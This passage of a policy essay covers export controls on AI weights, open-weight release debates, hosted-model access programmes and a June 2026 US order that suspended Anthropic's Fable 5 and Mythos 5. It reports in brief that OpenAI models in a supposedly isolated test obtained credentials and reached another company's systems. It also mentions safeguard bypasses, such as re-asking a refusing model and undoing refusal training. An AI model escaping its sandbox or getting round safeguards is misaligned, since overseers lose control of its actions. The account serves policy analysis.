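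The size of the weights also helps, because a laboratory can limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold them. The 2025 rule would have made this compulsory for exported weights. Companies would have had to set a maximum rate for every connection and put stricter limits on any that could leak the whole model within six months. For a 2.8-terabyte file, that threshold is about 178 kilobytes a second. A busy chatbot sends out more than that in ordinary answers, so the rule allowed faster connections, but only through a narrow interface that the company had reviewed to guard against theft. It also required vetted staff, windowless server rooms, and either round-the-clock guard patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time.

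None of this is likely to stop a determined intelligence service. In 2024, researchers at the RAND Corporation listed 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery and tampering with equipment before delivery. AI is making attack and defence faster. Woodward and Rogoyski note that a preview of one Anthropic model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser, the kind of software laboratories depend on.

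Woodward and Rogoyski also describe an accident in July 2026. Several of OpenAI's models were running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that the company believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who set up the test rather than any intent in the models. Nobody was trying to steal weights, but weights could also escape through a flaw in an environment's isolation.

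### After release

Once a developer publishes weights, a government can order it to take them down, but it can't find all the copies. A licence on the published model binds only companies that care about their reputation. AISI says that users with the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. They can also run the model where nobody monitors them. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again.

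Chip controls do little to prevent misuse at this stage. If Kimi K3's weights were compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes and fit in the memory of 18 H100s. Three eight-chip servers would be enough, and at $2 per chip per hour they would rent for about $48 an hour, which a criminal gang could easily afford. Those 24 chips are far below the 758 H100s at which the November 2026 rule on remote access starts to apply.

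A control on model weights has to work before the weights are published, and it can bind only developers the government has power over. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 over the internet on July 16 and promised to release the weights by July 27. British and American officials could test the model between those dates, but only the Chinese government could stop the release.

### Should the strongest models stay closed?

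The main argument for keeping the most capable weights closed is that publication is permanent. If a closed model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can add safeguards, ban users or withdraw it. The developer can't correct the same mistake with an open model. A delay is also useful even if open models eventually catch up. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards.

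Supporters of open release point out that users can run an open model privately, adapt it and keep it for as long as they like. Some safety research is impossible without the weights. Open models are often cheaper. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro was less capable.

In June 2026, companies and governments in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's two best models without warning, which strengthened the case for open models outside the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one hedge against another cutoff, because no foreign government can switch off a copy on a country's own computers. They add that this hedge is more politically exposed than people assume, and most of the strongest open models come from China.

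In the United States, the argument is also about competition. In 2024 a Commerce Department agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended monitoring them. At the time, no open model could have completed a simulated attack like AISI's. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes how the release of Kimi K3 made a year of unresolved policy arguments urgent all at once. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that the United States has bet on frontier models that may be losing ground to cheaper open ones. A ban on publishing American weights would make that worse, and anyone who wanted an open model could still download a Chinese one.

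The case for restricting a model is strong when its dangerous abilities go well beyond those of any open model, and weak when open models already match them. The 2025 entry drew roughly this line, but it relied on the number of operations used in training, which is a poor guide to danger. Tests like those run on Kimi K3 would be a better basis. A developer could publish the weights once defenders had had access to the model for several months and open models were nearly as capable.

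Such a policy would need China's cooperation to have much effect. China has some reason to cooperate, because criminals can use an open model against Chinese companies as easily as against American ones. But Chinese developers have gained users around the world by publishing weights, and Beijing would be giving up that advantage while its companies are still short of chips.

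## Restricting access to hosted models

A developer that runs a model on its own computers keeps control of it after customers have paid. Every question and answer passes through those computers, so the developer can turn away a customer, block a request or switch the model off. Unlike a chipmaker, it can also see how customers use its product.

### The provider's tools

The simplest restriction is for providers to refuse accounts and block connections from certain countries, although users can get around the block with software that disguises their location. In September 2025 Anthropic also banned any company more than half owned by firms from places Anthropic doesn't serve, such as China, wherever the company operates. Like BIS's headquarters test, this ban is easy to evade if a reseller it doesn't cover will buy access and pass it on.

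Identity checks can restrict access further. OpenAI requires individuals who want fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work to prove who they are, pay for a subscription and log in with a physical security key. The secret on the key can't be copied, so it is harder for an approved person to sell the same account to many people. The checks can also go wrong. OpenAI removed some people's access after finding an error in its verification process, and told them to apply again.

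A provider can also filter requests. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and answers. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the blocked requests, so an honest programmer gets a weaker answer instead of none. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, which some customers dislike.

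As a last resort, a provider can withdraw the model worldwide within hours, but customers who have built it into their own products lose access just as quickly.

### Programmes for vetted users

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected defenders instead of releasing it generally. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Partners use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, and share what they learn as far as they can. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use.

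By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, provided they met its security requirements. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Samsung and NATO had joined.

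This order of priority makes sense, but it leaves out small organisations that face the same attackers. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need such tools. In October it introduced three levels of access that security teams can apply for, and said that Glasswing members would move to one called Specialized Access.

OpenAI built its programme around applications from the start. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a specialised model in May. The company now calls the programme Daybreak.

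| Level of access | Who can get it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Verified adults, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on some models, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Fewer refusals on the strongest general models, and a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red businesses with a separate approval | The newest specialised model, only from network addresses registered in advance |

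OpenAI lets members test only systems they own or have permission to test. They may not resell their access, lend it to customers or build it into a product. The looser settings stay off until an administrator turns them on for particular staff or projects, so one approval doesn't open the model to a whole company.

Programmes that restrict access to hosted models resemble the closed system for controlled drugs, except that a company decides who can register. If the DEA refuses to register a pharmacy, the pharmacy can demand a hearing, whereas OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed identity check or explain why it failed.

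### Eighteen days in June

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Within days, the government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company now needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). In US export rules, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or any company not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore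 covered a British engineer in California and some of Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so that night it switched off both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the order didn't cover. Its older models stayed available.

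Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick lifted the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but Fable 5 stayed offline. The text quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) let him change the list "at any time". More than 100 American companies and federal agencies were on it, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

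The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick said he could restore the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

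Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in over 99% of cases the classifier blocks the technique Amazon reported, but that it also flags harmless programming work more often.

### How serious was the risk?

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious weakness. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

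Anthropic's own statements gave officials some reason to worry. The company had kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. On June 2, a week before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the reported weakness was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws. Its later tests, including one of Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from China, supported this. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model impossible to misuse, so applying the government's standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

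The public evidence supports Anthropic on the specific finding, but most of it comes from Anthropic, and the government has published no technical case. If a freely available Chinese model could find the same flaws, cutting off foreigners' access to Fable 5 kept little from an adversary. Officials may have feared that one gap in the safeguards meant there were others, which would be a reasonable ground for a short pause. That reasoning applies less well to Mythos 5, because only vetted defenders had it and the report concerned Fable's safeguards.

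### Can export law cover a hosted model?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which BIS can send to tell a company that it needs a licence for particular transactions, without issuing a public rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and section 744.22 of the EAR, on military intelligence. The order depended on three claims that the department had not tested before.

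The first is that a model is an item export law can control. The law covers "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter named no such item. Weights are the best fit, as Rozenshtein argues, and they had briefly been on the control list. But ordinary users of a hosted model never receive its weights, so a control on them would apply mainly to Anthropic's foreign staff, who might be needed to fix the safeguards.

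Some of a model's answers could also count as technology, such as instructions for using a controlled hacking tool. However, the order covered every answer to every foreigner, including recipes and homework help.

The government also had to show that using a model over a network is an export. The deemed-export rule applies to a foreigner inside the United States only if there is a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling a chatbot's reply a release is a considerable stretch, because the user sees neither the weights nor the code. BIS itself had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

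The government's best argument for restricting access is that a rival can copy a model's abilities by training on its replies, a technique called distillation, so access starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology. But the Harvard essay notes that the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Congress also seems to doubt that BIS can already restrict access, since the Remote Access Security Act would grant it that power.

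The third claim is that a military-intelligence provision can cover every foreign person. Section 744.22 covers military-intelligence uses and users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick wrote that there was an unacceptable risk of such users getting the models. The worry is plausible, because a Chinese intelligence officer could use an account opened in France. But if that justified a worldwide ban, the provision's list of countries would serve very little purpose. Mayer Brown accepts that the risk has a basis in the public record, but calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person on these grounds.

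In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they said the 2018 Act requires. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the kind of letter the department had sent did not require one.

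### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its legal software on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and said that losing the model threatened its business (The Next Web, 2026).

Legion argued that no statute gave the department this power. It cited a law that protects "informational materials", such as books and films, from sanctions. That law limits the president's emergency economic powers, which are separate from the 2018 Act, so it would help Legion mainly if the government relied on those powers instead.

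Its broader argument relies on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Rasser (2026) notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February decision striking down the administration's emergency tariffs.

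The department lifted the order a week after Legion sued, and no ruling on these arguments is publicly known. The government can argue that there is no order left to cancel. Legion can reply that Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls, which is sometimes enough for a court to keep hearing a case. Without a ruling, the department could use the same theory against another model.

### Rules made by private letter

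BIS has often used private letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says this order used a familiar method but was unusually broad. A letter about one Chinese factory affects a few suppliers, whereas this one affected a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

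Speed and secrecy have some advantages, since a public rule takes months and publishing the details of a weakness before the developer fixes it would help attackers. This justifies withholding technical details for a few weeks, but not the legal basis for the order or the conditions for lifting it. Without this information, other developers couldn't tell what they had to do to avoid the same treatment.

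Secrecy also made it hard to rule out favouritism. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but also develops competing models. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, which had declared it a "supply chain risk" after the company sought to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, as saying he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about security. Kessler denied that the order rested on a phone call and said the government had made its own assessment of the risks.

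Anthropic objected that the order followed no transparent process set by statute, but it did not oppose government control as such. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also wanted the government to have the power to block models that the testers found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism.

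### Review before release

Ten days before the order, President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models. It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, then work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. According to Rasser, the executive order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

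The June letter made this framework look less voluntary. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the framework. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't "quite" optimal.

In its June 30 announcement, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and prompt notice of significant misuse. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common score for ways around a model's safeguards. The draft score has four parts:

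- how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to use
- how easily others could find it

A shared score would have been useful in June, when the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a report was. But companies that sell models benefit from low scores, so someone independent would need to check the scores.

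The US government had already helped to test Fable 5 before its release, but this did not prevent the dispute, so officials also need agreed steps for problems that appear later. Rasser proposes a new agency, created by law, that could carry out an emergency review within 72 hours and order temporary limits. It would then have to publish written findings within 30 days. A narrow weakness might require only a fix and closer monitoring, while a grave threat could justify an emergency order.

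His proposal would give the government options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. The agency would need far more staff than the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body. He says the center has about 30 people and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. Britain's equivalent spends about ten times as much.

### What the shutdown meant for allies

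The June 12 order treated British and Japanese users the same way as Russian ones. Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers in allied countries had no remedy under their contracts for the sudden loss of access. The June 26 exemptions went to American organisations, so foreign members of Glasswing kept waiting for Mythos 5. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

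Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch". Christakis rejects that description in *The Anthropic episode* and argues that the order was not a deliberate move against Europe or other allies. He is probably right about the motive, since the order did not single out any ally and the shutdown also affected Americans. But a French hospital that relied on the model would still have lost access to it.

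Competitors saw the shutdown as an opportunity. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2. According to Lawfare, the Japanese developer Sakana advertised its new model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

Woodward and Rogoyski compare access to hosted models with access to satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny civilian GPS in a crisis, and Europe, despite being an ally for decades, built its own system, Galileo. Few countries could do the same with AI. The cost of training a leading model rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for such models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on domestic computers and pool resources with their neighbours.

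A guarantee about access to hosted models would have to come from the US government, because an American order overrides Anthropic's or OpenAI's contracts. The government could promise notice before a cutoff, for example, or an exemption for the teams that defend allied governments' networks.

### Sorting users by nationality

Anthropic could have kept the models running for Americans if it had been able to identify foreign users, but citizenship is hard to verify. A network address shows roughly where a connection comes from, and a payment card shows which bank issued it, but neither shows the user's citizenship. A driving licence usually doesn't either, and about half of Americans have no passport. The provider would also have to recognise permanent residents, who may use the models although they are foreign citizens.

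With so many users, even a low rate of problem cases would take a lot of staff time. If 200 million people had to prove their status and 1% of cases needed ten minutes of a reviewer's time, the two million reviews would take about 333,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 170 people. The provider would also hold copies of an enormous number of identity documents, which would make it a target for thieves.

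Companies could check their own staff, since American employers already record whether each new employee is a citizen, a permanent resident or another authorised worker. But the provider would have to trust those records, and the employer would have to block restricted staff from every tool that uses the model. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* describes the extreme case, in which an international law firm assigns access to tools by citizenship rather than by job.

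Access is hardest to restrict when customers build the model into their own products. A travel company's chatbot may send Anthropic questions from thousands of people, all under the company's account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that compliance could extend to such connections and to automated agents that send requests with no person present. Either the travel company checks every traveller's nationality, or the provider bars the model from public products, as OpenAI does with Daybreak.

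Nationality is also a poor indicator of whether someone will misuse a model. Even a perfect nationality check would shut out a British nurse and admit an American criminal, or an American who rents out an account to a foreign intelligence service. An order aimed at military intelligence could instead require providers to screen companies by ownership, investigate unusual patterns of use and limit the strongest hacking abilities to vetted organisations. Providers already do much of this. The settlement at the end of June also worked without checking the public's nationality. Approved organisations got Mythos 5, and everyone else got Fable 5 with a stricter filter.
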